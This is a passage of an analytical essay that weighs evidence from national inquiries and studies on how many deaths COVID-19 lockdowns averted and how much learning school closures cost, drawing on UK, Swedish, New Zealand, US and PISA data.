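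Other critics are less careful. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reports the objections of two Oxford academics, Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson. They rightly complain that the estimate mixes legal restrictions with voluntary changes in behaviour. They also note that the Inquiry criticised ministers for confusing scenarios with forecasts, and then presented a scenario as a finding. But the article also reports them as saying that the modelling never appeared as a peer-reviewed study in a scientific journal, when in fact *Science Translational Medicine* published it in July 2021.

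### Late even without a lockdown

Sweden is a partial test of Hallett's idea that lighter measures might have been enough, because it never ordered people to stay at home. In its final report, published in February 2022, Sweden's Corona Commission found that relying on advice and voluntary compliance was broadly correct. It was not persuaded that long or repeated compulsory lockdowns are a necessary part of the response to an epidemic. Yet it also found that Sweden should have taken stronger measures in February and March 2020, and that the government had left too much to its public health agency. So the commission most sympathetic to voluntary measures made the same complaint about timing as the British one. The next section covers how far Sweden's early deaths support that complaint.

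Australia's COVID-19 Response Inquiry panel, which reported to the government in October 2024, judged that the country had done well by international standards, partly because it closed its borders early. It also found that trust had since eroded and that people would be unlikely to accept many of the same measures again. The inquiry's terms of reference excluded decisions the states and territories had made on their own, so it could not directly judge many of the long lockdowns and school closures, and both sides of the argument should be wary of citing it on those.

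### When the restrictions outlasted their reasons

New Zealand's Royal Commission comes closest to the view that early restrictions were justified and later ones went on too long. The first of its two reports, published in November 2024, found that the country's strict lockdowns had helped save many lives. The microbiologist Siouxsie Wiles told the Science Media Centre that the finding was no surprise, and that New Zealanders had spent less time in lockdown than people in many other countries.

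The second phase of New Zealand's inquiry covered February 2021 to October 2022, with new commissioners and wider terms of reference, according to The Spinoff's *Covid-19 inquiry makes final findings on spending, mandates and lockdowns*. *Whītiki Aotearoa* (NZ Royal Commission COVID-19 Lessons Learned, March 2026) concludes that the country did well overall and that most decisions were considered and appropriate. But it also finds that the government did not adapt early enough to later variants, which spread far more easily and reached a population already tired of restrictions. The commissioners heard from people who were angry that restrictions had stayed in force after circumstances changed, and from others who thought the protection was inadequate.

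Auckland's long lockdown of 2021 is the main example of a slow exit. Lynch (2026), in *Peters says COVID inquiry vindicates critics of mandates and lockdowns*, reports the finding that restrictions were appropriate at first but in some cases, particularly in Auckland, stayed in place longer than public health advice recommended. This criticism is serious and doesn't depend on hindsight, because the government had the advice at the time. It also makes it harder to blame overcautious health officials for the length of the lockdown.

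Politicians in the present government have taken more from the report than this. Winston Peters, the New Zealand First leader, says it raises serious questions about the previous Labour government's decisions. Simeon Brown, the health minister, told reporters that "options were available to end restrictions earlier", according to RNZ (2026), and that New Zealanders are still paying for Labour's choices. Beehive.govt.nz's *COVID-19 Inquiry released* (2026), the government's own announcement, stresses Auckland, public debt and house prices. The commissioners did make these findings, but someone who read only the announcement might not guess that they thought the response had gone well overall.

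The British and New Zealand inquiries disagree about exits less than they seem to, because both ask governments to let the length of a restriction depend on what it still achieves. The UK Inquiry criticises the government for lifting most of England's restrictions on 4 July 2020 despite advice that this was high-risk, and says that autumn's restrictions were too weak or too brief. This is close to the opposite of the complaint about Auckland, but nobody had a vaccine in the summer of 2020, whereas New Zealand was well into its vaccination programme by late 2021. The UK Inquiry approves of how the four governments left their last lockdown in 2021. They weighed the level of infection against the protection vaccines gave, and when the Delta variant arrived they postponed some planned relaxations so that more people could be vaccinated first.

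Germany has no comparable national verdict yet. The governing parties proposed a commission of inquiry in June 2025, in the Bundestag's *Einsetzung einer Enquete-Kommission „Aufarbeitung der Corona-Pandemie und Lehren für zukünftige pandemische Ereignisse"* (2025). The commission was still holding public hearings in April 2026, and the Bundestag's *Wortprotokoll der 20. Sitzung* (2026) records one on critical infrastructure and the role of the armed forces. The state of Thuringia has its own inquiry. Its interim report from June 2026, the Thüringer Landtag's *Zwischenbericht in Form eines Sachstandsberichts der Enquetekommission 8/1* (2026), describes the work so far and offers no final assessment.

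### Trust and the power to end restrictions

The inquiries that discuss trust give different reasons for its loss. In the UK, Hallett points to confusion between advice and law, and to reports of rule-breaking by ministers and advisers. The confusion undermined compliance and made some rules practically impossible for the police to enforce. *Whītiki Aotearoa* describes people who lost all faith in government and remain disengaged or hostile. The commissioners heard from people who had lost jobs because of vaccine mandates, so lockdowns only partly explain the loss of trust in New Zealand.

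The UK Inquiry's recommendations on ending restrictions include closer parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers, through safeguards such as time limits and regular reports on how ministers have used them. It also recommends that expert groups advise on economic and social effects, which might have given ministers advice on the harm of keeping schools closed for another month.

A time limit is weaker than an exit condition. It makes a government defend a restriction again on a set date, but the government can renew the restriction for any reason its parliament will accept. Exit conditions can also fail, as New Zealand's experience suggests. While the country was trying to eliminate the virus, the natural test for lifting a lockdown was that transmission had stopped. Once variants made elimination unfeasible, a government that held to that test would have had no way to end a lockdown.

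## How many deaths the restrictions averted

Estimates of the deaths that restrictions averted in the spring of 2020 range from about three million in eleven European countries to almost none. They differ mostly because researchers compared the actual outcome with different scenarios.

As before, *A* is the actual number of deaths and *C* the number there would have been with voluntary caution but no orders. Many studies start from a different number. Call it *N*, the deaths there would have been if nobody had changed their behaviour at all. Then

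*N* − *A* = (*N* − *C*) + (*C* − *A*)

The difference *N* − *A* is the effect of everything people did differently. It is the sum of *N* − *C*, the part due to voluntary caution, and *C* − *A*, the part due to the orders. A study that finds a very large value for *N* − *A* and another that finds a small value for *C* − *A* can both be right.

### Epidemic models

The estimate of three million comes from Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe*. They used daily deaths in eleven countries up to 4 May 2020 to infer the infections that had caused them some weeks earlier, and estimated that the reproduction number, *R*, had fallen from around 3.8 to 0.66 by early May, a drop of 82%. When they reran the model with *R* held at its starting value, it produced 3.1 million more deaths (range 2.8 to 3.5 million).

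This is an estimate of *N* − *A*, as Flaxman and colleagues acknowledge. They call the scenario without interventions "illustrative only" and accept that it overestimates deaths, because *R* would have fallen somewhat without any government action. (They also left out the extra deaths from overwhelmed hospitals, which lowers the estimate.) As a rough check, their infection figures imply a combined population of about 375 million, so 3.1 million deaths would have been one person in every 120 by early May. That is more than twice the 1.4 million excess deaths that *Lessons learned and lessons missed* estimates for 40 industrialised countries over a whole year. With so many people dying, others would have stopped filling restaurants even without government orders.

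The paper also attributes an 81% cut in transmission to lockdown in particular, a weaker claim than its estimate of total deaths averted. Like the model behind the UK Inquiry's figure of 23,000, the paper's model ties changes in *R* to the dates of government measures, so it may attribute to a lockdown a fall that began earlier. All eleven countries introduced their measures between 2 and 29 March, so close together that the model could not separate the effects of the measures other than lockdown.

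Sweden is a difficult case for the model because *R* fell there too, without a lockdown. The model accounts for this by letting the effect of the last measure vary by country. The last measure was lockdown in most countries but something milder in Sweden, so the model can attribute the fall in Sweden to a milder measure while attributing falls elsewhere to lockdown.

Another objection, from Kuhbandner and Homburg (2020), is less convincing. They point out that *R* falls even without restrictions as the virus runs out of people to infect, but Flaxman and colleagues estimate that at most 4% of the population had caught the virus, which would by itself lower *R* by only about 4%. The objection is stronger if the people most likely to catch and spread the virus caught it first. *The SARS-CoV-2 Pandemic in High Income Countries Such as Canada*, a paper that argues against lockdowns, cites a model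 by Colombo and colleagues that allows for such differences and estimates that 132,400 lives were saved. An estimate that low requires immunity to have ended most of the first wave by itself, which is hard to believe given the size of the second wave.

Governments used the figure less cautiously than the researchers who produced it. *The coronavirus response* reports that the Belgian state cited the paper in a legal case to argue that its policy had saved 120,000 lives.

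### Orders and voluntary caution

Separating the effect of stay-at-home orders from that of fear requires comparing places where people were similarly afraid but the orders differed. *Fear, Lockdown, and Diversion* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2020) used mobile phone data to compare visits to similar businesses on either side of county lines in the United States, where neighbouring counties in the same urban area often issued orders on different dates. Visits fell by about 60% overall, but the orders explained only about 7 percentage points of that. Visits began to fall before the orders took effect and fell further where more people were dying locally, and customers switched from busy shops to quieter ones. When states repealed their orders, visits recovered only modestly. Syverson told Chicago Booth, his business school, that the virus itself was the biggest cause of the pandemic recession.

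The result seems to have held after the first panic. A follow-up from the Becker Friedman Institute covered two later periods and again found that policy orders had modest effects. The effect was 8.9% in one comparison, versus 7.7% for the spring stay-at-home orders.

An epidemic grows when *R* is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1, so a small further cut in contact can matter a great deal. It therefore does not follow that orders account for a tenth of the lives saved. Suppose, for illustration, that caution alone had brought *R* down to 1.1 and orders cut it by another tenth, to 0.99. After ten rounds of infection, new infections would be 2.6 times their starting level without the orders and 0.9 times with them. The orders would have cut new infections at that point by nearly two thirds while changing behaviour only slightly.

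The county comparison may also miss part of the effect. An order in one county probably makes people in neighboring counties more careful, which narrows the difference between the counties. Shop visits are also a poor measure of infections. Goolsbee and Syverson found that the orders shifted a significant amount of business from restaurants and bars to grocery stores, and an hour in a bar is likely to spread more virus than a trip to buy food.

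Critics of lockdowns often cite this study to argue that the orders saved few lives. But if the orders barely changed how much people went out, they can't have caused most of the loss of trade either, so these critics should also accept that most of the economic damage in those months would have happened anyway. The same doesn't apply to school closures or bans on visiting the dying, where the rules left people no choice.

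### Pooled studies and their exclusions

The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke combined many studies into one estimate, which they later revised. The first version, in January 2022, found that lockdowns had reduced COVID-19 mortality by 0.2%, according to Fortune's *3 prominent economists slam covid lockdowns and school closures* (2022). Their 2023 book, *Did lockdowns work?*, puts the reduction at 3.2% for the spring of 2020. The peer-reviewed version, *Were COVID-19 lockdowns worth it?* (2024), concludes that the effect was "relatively small".

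The 3.2% estimate is relative to less strict policies such as Sweden's, not to doing nothing. It is therefore an attempt to estimate something close to *C* − *A*, and it doesn't conflict with a large *N* − *A*. Herby and his co-authors themselves think that voluntary distancing accounted for much of the reduction in deaths.

The main dispute is about which studies Herby and colleagues kept. According to their publisher, the Institute of Economic Affairs, they began with 19,646 potentially relevant studies and used 22. A critic at the Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health told PolitiFact that the first version had "redefined the term 'lockdown'" and disregarded many peer-reviewed studies. The point about the definition is fair, because they count any policy with at least one compulsory measure as a lockdown, so a country that only required masks would qualify. Herby and colleagues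 answer that their results describe the average package of measures in Europe and the United States that spring, when most governments imposed several at once.

Some of the exclusions are easy to defend. The review left out studies that project deaths from an epidemic model, including Flaxman and colleagues' paper, because such studies assume how much people would have changed their behaviour voluntarily. It kept only studies with a difference-in-differences design, which compares how deaths changed over the same period in places with stricter and laxer rules. This removes the effect of any permanent difference between the places.

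The problem remains that governments may impose stricter rules because they expect more deaths, which would make the rules look useless. Herby and colleagues think this bias is unimportant, because governments mostly copied their neighbours. They note that none of 37 European countries had more than one registered death per million people on the day its restrictions became strict. But deaths lag infections by weeks, so a country with few deaths could still have had a fast-growing epidemic and a government that feared it.

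Most importantly, Herby and colleagues excluded studies that look only at well-timed lockdowns, because they wanted to estimate the effect of the average lockdown. They decided on this rule in September 2021 and say they left it out of their published protocol by mistake. The rule is reasonable for judging what governments did overall. But if an early lockdown prevents many deaths and a late one few, the average of the two is a poor estimate of what a prompt government could achieve. Herby and colleagues doubt that timing mattered much, because places that the virus hit early had high death rates whatever their governments did.

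Other reviews were more favourable. In 2023 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, concluded that non-pharmaceutical interventions "can provide powerful, effective and prolonged reductions in viral transmission". Herby (2026) objects in *A Critique of Synthetic Control Method Studies on Covid-19 Policy* that the review assessed society's whole response rather than the compulsory part alone. If so, the review supports a large *N* − *A*. Its conclusion also concerns transmission, not deaths. A 2024 systematic review by Faruque Ahmed and colleagues, which Parmet cites in *Reflections and Revisionism*, found that lockdowns reduced the impact of COVID-19 but had notable unwanted effects.

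### Comparing American states

After the spring of 2020, restrictions varied more between American states, which makes their effects easier to compare. In *US State Restrictions and Excess COVID-19 Pandemic Deaths*, Ruhm (2024) covers July 2020 to June 2022, when the country had 1.18 million excess deaths. He scored each state on its restrictions, then used the ten strictest states to define a strong package and the ten laxest to define a weak one. He estimates that there would have been 271,000 to 447,000 more deaths if every state had adopted the weak package than if every state had adopted the strong one.

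The range reflects two ways of allowing for differences in how healthy states were before the pandemic. Ruhm gets the higher figure by comparing extra deaths per 100,000 people, and the lower one by comparing the percentage rise over each state's earlier death rate. Because the strict states had lower death rates before the pandemic, the first method probably overstates the number of deaths averted and the second probably understates it.

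This seems to directly contradict Lee's comparison of the states, which found no significant difference in mortality before vaccination began. The start date explains part of the conflict. Between March and May 2020, half of all American COVID-19 deaths occurred in Connecticut, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York, which have 12% of the population. These states later had strict rules, so a count that begins in March adds deaths from before policies diverged to the strict states' total. Ruhm excludes those months because he attributes most of the deaths in them to bad luck. He also includes the period after vaccines arrived, when Lee agrees that the laxer states did worse. But Ruhm found one of the widest gaps in the second half of 2020, when almost no one had been vaccinated, so the two analyses still partly disagree.

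Ruhm's study is weak evidence that lockdowns in particular averted deaths. His strong package includes mask rules and vaccine mandates, and these were associated with fewer deaths. Stay-at-home orders, limits on gatherings and closures of bars, restaurants and schools were largely unrelated to deaths when he examined them separately. He suggests that they may have helped most before July 2020, or that states imposed them in response to rising infections, which would hide any benefit.

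Even the effect of the whole package is uncertain. Ruhm had only 51 observations, one for each state and the District of Columbia, so he could not control for much else. Differences in mask-wearing, movement and vaccination were associated with 49% to 79% of the gap between the packages. He treats these differences as ways the rules worked, but people in states that adopted mandates may already have been more willing to get vaccinated. The vaccine mandates he examined covered only state and school employees, so they can't have directly caused most vaccinations.

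### Sensitivity to analysts' choices

All these studies involve decisions that a reasonable person could have made differently. For *Epidemic outcomes following government responses to COVID-19* (2024), Eran Bendavid and Chirag Patel built 99,736 models, each with a different combination of such decisions. Together, the models covered 16 kinds of government response in 181 countries and four outcomes, including COVID-19 deaths and excess deaths. In 42% of the models, outcomes improved after restrictions became stricter. In *100,000 models show that not much was learned*, Patel and Bendavid take this as a warning about the bold claims that scientists and public health institutions made during the pandemic.

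The exercise shows that a determined analyst could get almost any answer from this kind of data. It doesn't show that restrictions had a 42% chance of helping, because counting models gives bad ones the same weight as good ones, and the majority result is very weak evidence if most of the models share a flaw. For example, governments tended to tighten the rules when infections were rising, so a model that doesn't properly account for this is likely to show outcomes getting worse after a restriction.

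Simple comparisons between countries don't settle how many deaths the restrictions averted either. Lim, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Why Similar Policies Resulted In Different COVID-19 Outcomes*, report that death rates in the first two years varied more than a hundredfold although most countries used similar measures, and that strictness, income and age explain only a small part of this. They point instead to culture and how readily a society responds to risk. *Explaining international differences in excess mortality due to Covid-19*, which averages over many statistical models, finds the rule of law and control of corruption to be robust predictors of excess mortality. Neither finding means that restrictions are useless, since a well-run country may need fewer orders and may get more out of the ones it issues.

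### Sweden compared with whom?

Sweden is the closest thing to a test of how a rich country would have fared without a lockdown, and people on both sides cite it. It did far worse than its Nordic neighbours in 2020, but its excess mortality over three years was close to Norway's and well below the European median.

Neither the other Nordic countries nor the European median is obviously the right comparison for Sweden. The other Nordic countries resemble Sweden in wealth, household size and trust in government, but the virus may have been spreading more widely in Sweden before any of these countries acted. Sweden did better than the European median, but that median includes poorer countries with weaker health services, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of lockdowns. It does refute the prediction that a country without a lockdown was bound to have one of the worst outcomes on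 the continent.

To avoid choosing a single neighbour for comparison, several economists have used the synthetic control method to compare Sweden with a weighted mix of countries that locked down. They choose the weights so that the mix matches Sweden as closely as possible before the lockdowns, and treat the later gap as the effect of Sweden's policy. Ege, Mellace and Menon (2023) estimate in *The unseen toll* that a lockdown would have prevented up to about 4,411 of the 46,554 deaths from all causes in Sweden between the end of February and the end of September 2020. Two other studies estimate that a lockdown would have reduced COVID-19 deaths during the first wave by about 40%.

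Herby reviews five such studies and thinks the effects they report are all noise. He co-wrote the pooled estimate, so he has a stake in the answer, but his main criticism is sound. Four of the studies match Sweden to its artificial twin using only 13 to 25 days of data, from a time when the virus had barely arrived and countries were testing in different ways. Ege and colleagues use 20 weeks, but most of those weeks came before the epidemic and so are little help in predicting how it would spread. When they applied their method to countries where there should have been no effect, the results varied so much that a gap as large as Sweden's would occur by chance about one time in six.

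Herby also tested the method by splitting Sweden into four imaginary countries, according to the week in which each region took its winter holiday, and applying the method to each. Residents of regions with a holiday in week 9 of 2020 brought home more infections from the Alps. All four groups had the same policy, but only the week 9 regions showed a notable benefit from a hypothetical lockdown. In the others, the estimated benefit was much smaller and had turned negative by the end of the summer.

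He concludes that the method detects where the virus arrived first, not what a lockdown would have done. He may be right, but the result has another explanation. A lockdown can prevent many deaths only where there are many infections to stop, so the benefit should be largest in the week 9 regions even if lockdowns work well. His test casts doubt on any single figure for all of Sweden, but it can't show that a lockdown in the worst-hit regions would have achieved nothing.

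### Averted or only postponed

An estimate of deaths averted in the first wave, such as Flaxman and colleagues', can't be applied to the whole pandemic. A person who avoids the virus in April and dies of it in November counts as a death averted in a study that stops in the summer.

Atkeson and Kissler (2024), in *The Impact of Vaccines and Behavior on US Cumulative Deaths from COVID-19*, follow the American epidemic over the four years to February 2024. They argue that people gained from delaying infection mainly if the delay lasted until they had been vaccinated. Nearly every American was going to catch the virus eventually, and an estimated 94% had done so by late 2022, but a first infection was far more dangerous to someone without a vaccine. Tests on blood donors suggest that well under 20% of Americans had been infected by January 2021, and that about 68% got a vaccine before their first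 infection.

If a first infection would have been four times as deadly for that 68% without the vaccine, vaccination saved about 845,000 lives. A fuller model gives a preferred estimate of just under 800,000:

| Scenario in the model | COVID-19 deaths, February 2020 to February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Behaviour and vaccines as they were | 1,180,000 |
| Same behaviour, no vaccines | 1,979,000 |
| Vaccines from late December 2020, no change in behaviour before then | 3,345,000 |

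The second row shows that caution without a vaccine would mostly have postponed infections, and the third that vaccines without caution would have come too late for most people. Atkeson and Kissler reject subtracting the first row from the third to claim that changes in behaviour saved over two million lives, because in the third scenario more than 60,000 Americans a day die at the peak, and people would have stayed home long before that, whatever the government told them.

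Atkeson and Kissler's figure of 800,000 doesn't isolate the effect of lockdowns, because they don't separate government orders from voluntary caution. They stress how similar the response was across all fifty states. The figure also depends on how dangerous they assume a first infection is without a vaccine, and on data from blood donors, who are not a random sample of the population. But the broad result doesn't depend on fine details of the model. Kissler has advised the vaccine maker Moderna.

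Delaying infection until vaccination saved many lives, yet Norway did not finish well ahead of Sweden, partly because most Swedes also delayed infection, without an order to stay at home. Sweden did so less successfully in 2020, and some of the people who died that year would have lived for years with more protection. Others were frail enough that they would probably have died by 2022 anyway, which would help explain why the three-year totals are so close.

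Nobody could count on a vaccine in March 2020. Atkeson and Kissler cite a prominent 2006 study of pandemic influenza, which concluded that vaccination would have "almost no effect" if it began more than 120 days after the first case worldwide. Americans kept infections down for much longer than that, which came as a surprise. A government that locked down that spring was therefore delaying infections without knowing how much the delay would help. Vaccines made the delay far more valuable than it might have been, but giving the decision full credit for that would be outcome bias.

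### What would narrow the range

The best-supported conclusion is that people's changes in behaviour, taken together, prevented many deaths where vaccines arrived before most people had been infected. Much of the change was fairly clearly voluntary, at least in rich countries during the first wave. The separate effect of orders is far less certain. For the spring of 2020, the pooled estimate implies about 3% fewer deaths than under milder policies, while two of the Swedish studies imply about 40% fewer. The true effect probably varied a lot with how early the order came and how careful people already were, so there may be no single figure. The evidence doesn't support the claim that lockdowns saved three million lives in Europe, or the claim that they saved nobody.

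More analysis of the same data is unlikely to improve the estimates much. Atkeson and Kissler point out that no American blood survey used a sample designed to represent the population, so even the number of infections is uncertain. Regular tests on a random sample would have shown whether infections were already falling when an order took effect. Ruhm had no data on the rules that cities and school districts set. A dated record of those local orders would fill that gap, and data on who obeyed them would also help.

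Governments could learn still more from how they lift restrictions. A country that already plans to reopen in stages could choose at random which of several similar districts reopens first. Infections would still cross district boundaries, and some people would think the choice unfair, but comparing similar districts that reopened a few weeks apart would give better evidence of what an order adds than anything from 2020.

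## What school closures cost and what they achieved

Opinion has moved further on school closures than on any other restriction, and some of the politicians who ordered them now call them a mistake. The effects of closures are easier to measure than those of lockdowns in general, because schools test children regularly and neighbouring places often reopened their schools at different times. This lets researchers compare otherwise similar children.

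### From test scores to months of schooling

Learning loss is how far pupils' attainment falls below what earlier cohorts or trends would predict. It includes slower learning than usual, though the name suggests only forgetting. In *Inequality in learning is a major concern after school closures*, van de Werfhorst (2021) thinks "learning delay" may be a better term.

Researchers usually express the loss in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely pupils' scores are spread. If scores follow a bell curve, a loss of 0.1 SD moves a pupil from the middle of the ranking to about the 46th percentile. To turn a loss into time, divide it by what pupils normally gain in a year:

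share of a school year lost = loss in SD ÷ usual yearly gain in SD

The best-known estimate of learning loss comes from the Netherlands, where primary schools closed on 16 March 2020 for eight weeks. Dutch pupils sit national tests in January or February and again in June, so in 2020 the tests fell just before and just after the closure. *Learning loss due to school closures during the COVID-19 pandemic* (Engzell, Frey and Verhagen, 2021) compared pupils' progress between the two tests with progress in the three previous years. The data covered about 350,000 children aged 8 to 11, from 15% of the country's primary schools. On average, pupils ended up 3.16 percentile points, or 0.08 standard deviations, lower than expected.

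If pupils usually gain 0.40 SD in a year, a loss of 0.08 SD is a fifth of a school year, or about eight weeks. Schools were closed for almost exactly that long, so children would have learned nothing new at home. If the usual gain is nearer 0.30 SD, the loss is more than ten weeks, and children knew less after the closure than before it. But some studies estimate a gain of 0.80 SD for the youngest of these pupils, in which case the loss is only four weeks and home learning worked about half as well as school. Engzell and colleagues prefer the lower estimates because those match pupils' progress in their own data from earlier years.

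The middle of this range is more plausible because Dutch pupils went back only half-time until 7 June, according to *Sharp increase in inequality in education in times of the COVID-19-pandemic*. Four weeks of half-time teaching meant another two weeks lost, so by the June tests children had missed closer to ten weeks of lessons than eight. A learning loss of ten weeks would then mean that they had made no progress, rather than regressed.

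### How solid the Dutch estimate is

The estimate assumes that the trend of earlier years would have continued. If attainment would have stayed level instead, the loss is 2.51 points, about a fifth smaller. The design otherwise deals well with the most common objection to claims about learning loss, that attainment was already falling. Any effect of smartphones or a dislike of books builds up over years, so it cannot explain a sudden drop between February and June.

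Most of the 3.16-point fall probably reflects things that children had not learned, rather than a lack of practice at sitting tests. Engzell and colleagues checked this with a test in which pupils read words aloud against the clock, which requires no knowledge of the curriculum. Scores on it fell by only 1.19 points.

Children with the least educated parents lost about 40% more learning than the average pupil, and up to 60% more in comparisons between children of the same family. These children are 8% of the population, so their losses are weak evidence about most working-class families. Losses varied even more between schools, from nothing to ten percentile points or more. Engzell and colleagues expected larger losses in other countries because the Netherlands had a short closure and nearly universal internet access.

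Students fell behind during the pandemic, broadly as expected. In a 2023 meta-analysis, Betthäuser, Bach-Mortensen and Engzell pooled 42 studies from 15 countries and found an average deficit of 0.14 standard deviations (SD), which they convert to about 35% of a school year. The deficit opened early in the pandemic and had not closed by 2022. It was larger in maths than in reading, and larger among poorer children. *The heterogeneity of Covid-19 learning loss across Italian primary and middle schools* lists three pooled averages, between 0.14 and 0.19 SD. A typical yearly gain in primary school is between 0.30 and 0.60 SD, so even if 0.14 SD is right, it could mean anything from about a quarter to nearly half of a school year, a range that headlines about "months lost" rarely mention.

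The pooled figure also includes the effects of everything else that happened to children in the pandemic, such as illness, bereavement and parents losing their jobs. Isolating the effect of the closures requires comparing places that went through the same pandemic but handled schooling differently.

### Remote and in-person teaching in the United States

In the 2020–21 school year, some American school districts taught in person from August while others nearby taught online until spring. Jack, Halloran, Okun and Oster (2023) compared the share of pupils passing state tests in districts within the same state and local labour market, across eleven states. Between 2019 and 2021 the pass rate fell by an average of 12.8 percentage points in maths and 6.8 in English. The fall was about 13 points smaller in maths and 8 points smaller in English in districts that taught fully in person than in those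 that taught fully online.

Goldhaber, Kane and colleagues (2023) used a different test, taken by 2.1 million pupils in 10,000 schools, and found that remote teaching was a main reason why the gap between rich and poor schools widened. The gap in maths did not widen where schools taught in person. Among schools that taught remotely, those with many poor pupils lost far more than those with few, and the worst-affected group lost roughly half a year of maths. Poorer districts were also more likely to stay remote.

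Both studies are observational. People in districts that stayed remote tended to be more worried about the virus, and in some of those districts fewer pupils took the 2021 tests. But the two studies used different tests and covered different pupils, and their results point in the same direction. A gap this large between neighbouring districts is also hard to explain by selection alone.

The Education Recovery Scorecard, a Harvard and Stanford project that puts districts' results on a common scale, found that attainment also fell in districts where schools had barely closed after the summer of 2020. Losses were larger where more people had died of COVID-19 or where families' daily lives were more disrupted. Defenders of the closures cite this to argue that the pandemic caused the losses. The findings are good evidence that remote teaching didn't cause the whole decline, but the closures may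 still have contributed, because nearly every American school had shut from March 2020 until the summer. Even children in districts that reopened early had missed about three months of classroom teaching, longer than the entire Dutch closure.

### How much has come back

According to the Scorecard, the average American pupil in spring 2024 was still almost half a grade behind 2019 pupils in both maths and reading. Districts in the richest tenth were nearly four times as likely to have recovered as those in the poorest tenth.

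On the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), the main American national test, maths scores for nine- and ten-year-olds rose two points between 2022 and 2024, leaving them three points below 2019. Maths scores for thirteen- and fourteen-year-olds stayed eight points below 2019. Reading scores fell by another two points in both age groups between 2022 and 2024, although schools were open throughout.

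Reading results in England rose slightly, unlike those in America. The share of eleven-year-olds reaching the expected standard was 73% in 2019 and 75% in both 2022 and 2025. In maths, the share fell from 79% in 2019 to 71% in 2022 and had recovered only to 74% by 2025. This is roughly what one would expect if closures did the harm, because maths seems to depend more on lessons, whereas many parents read with their children anyway. The American fall in reading after 2022 fits less well with this account and needs another explanation.

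Nobody knows yet how the missed months of school will affect these children as adults. Some studies of school days lost for other reasons find lower earnings decades later, while others find that the effect fades. Forecasts of trillions in lost income assume that the effect lasts.

### Falls where schools stayed open

The newest international results are harder to reconcile with the view that closures explain the decline. The Programme for International Student Assessment (PISA) tested 760,000 pupils aged 15 in 91 countries and economies in 2025. The tests are run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich countries. Across those members, maths scores fell by 9 points and reading scores by 14 between 2022 and 2025, while science scores held steady, according to OECD's *International launch of PISA 2025* (2026). Maths scores had already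 dropped by a record 15 points between 2018 and 2022. OECD estimates that the share of pupils who performed poorly in all three subjects rose from 16% to 20%.

OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* treats 20 points as about a year's learning at that age. The standard deviation of PISA scores is about 100 points, so a year's learning is only about 0.2 SD for 15-year-olds, half of what Dutch primary pupils gain. This makes it hard to say how much of the fall in maths scores between 2018 and 2022 came from the pandemic, because the answer depends on how the learning deficit is converted into points. The pooled deficit of 0.14 SD is 14 PISA points if converted directly, which is nearly the whole fall, but only 7 points if treated as 35% of a school year, which is less than half of it.

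Average reading scores peaked around 2012 and have fallen ever since, so their decline began long before the pandemic. Maths scores fell especially sharply after 2018, which fits a pandemic effect much better. The OECD's director for education, Andreas Schleicher, told K-12 Dive that the decline "started much earlier and it continues", and that the pandemic is therefore "not a compelling explanation". He is probably right about reading, but the pandemic could still have steepened a more gradual decline in maths that had already begun.

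Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores fell by 20 points among pupils from advantaged homes but by only 4 among those from disadvantaged homes. In both the Dutch and the American studies, disadvantaged pupils lost more from remote teaching. One would expect the same pattern if the latest fall were a delayed effect of closures, so this is another reason to doubt that it is.

Comparisons between countries support the same conclusion. Between February and June 2020, schools closed for around 20 weeks in Costa Rica and Colombia, while Sweden's lower schools stayed open. Between 2022 and 2025, reading scores did not change significantly in Costa Rica, but fell by about 9 points in Colombia and about 21 in Sweden. The Swedish pupils tested in 2025 were 10 or 11 in the spring of 2020, so their schools had stayed open. The OECD concludes that there is no simple relationship between the length of closures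 and later reading scores, though it adds that the pandemic may have sped up deeper changes in habits.

Ten-year trends show just as little sign of a link:

| Place | Reading | Maths | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | −7 | −9 | 0 |
| United States | −7 | −10 | +4 |
| New Zealand | −12 | −19 | −5 |
| OECD average | −27 | −24 | −7 |
| Sweden | −36 | −33 | −9 |
| Germany | −44 | −45 | −24 |

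*Average change in PISA points per decade, 2015 to 2025, from OECD. Some of the smaller changes may be due to chance.*

Germany and the United Kingdom closed their schools for similar periods, yet German scores fell about five times as much. The United States, where many pupils learned remotely for a year, did better than Sweden. Unlike the British and German figures, the American ones come with a warning and need some caution. According to Chalkbeat's *PISA results 2025 show US gaining as other countries decline* (2026), too few schools responded for the OECD to rule out bias or determine its direction.

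These comparisons are seriously limited because countries also differ in immigration, curriculum, phone use and much else, and an effect of ten points could easily disappear among differences of forty. The OECD's comparison also covers closures only up to June 2020, before the long second round in Germany and the United States. The table is good evidence that closures are not the main reason scores fell more in some countries than in others, but weak evidence that closures did no harm. The Dutch and American studies outweigh it on that question because they compare like with like.

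Sweden's younger children provide a better test. Hallin, Danielsson, Nordström and Fälth (2022) compared reading assessments of about 97,000 Swedish pupils in the first three years of school, before and during the pandemic. Pupils read as well as earlier cohorts had, the share of weak readers did not grow, and children from poorer homes did not fall behind. The assessment covered only reading, and teachers chose whether to use it, so the schools may not be typical. But Swedish children also lived through the pandemic, with many more deaths around them than in Norway or Denmark, and many stayed at home whenever they had a cough. If illness and upheaval were enough to cause the losses seen elsewhere, those losses should have appeared in Sweden too.

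If all of this evidence is right, closures may have caused a sudden loss of some weeks or months of learning, largest among poor children and in maths, on top of a separate decline that began earlier and has continued. Critics who blame closures for every bad test result since 2020 overstate their case, as do defenders who cite the older decline as if it disproved the sudden loss.

### Absence and mental health

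More children miss school than before the pandemic. Across OECD countries, the average share of pupils aged nine or ten who were absent at least once every other week rose from 10.7% in 2019 to 14.8% in 2023. In England, the share of pupils missing at least a tenth of their lessons doubled from 10.9% in 2018–19 to 22.3% in 2022–23, and has fallen only slowly since.

School closures may have caused some of the absence that is often offered as a rival explanation for low scores. The OECD suggests that parents may have come to value regular attendance less after the pandemic, and that working from home may have made it easier to let a child stay home. Governments that told families for months that learning at home was good enough may have persuaded some of them. This is a guess about motives, and comparing attendance in places with short and long closures would test it better than any survey.

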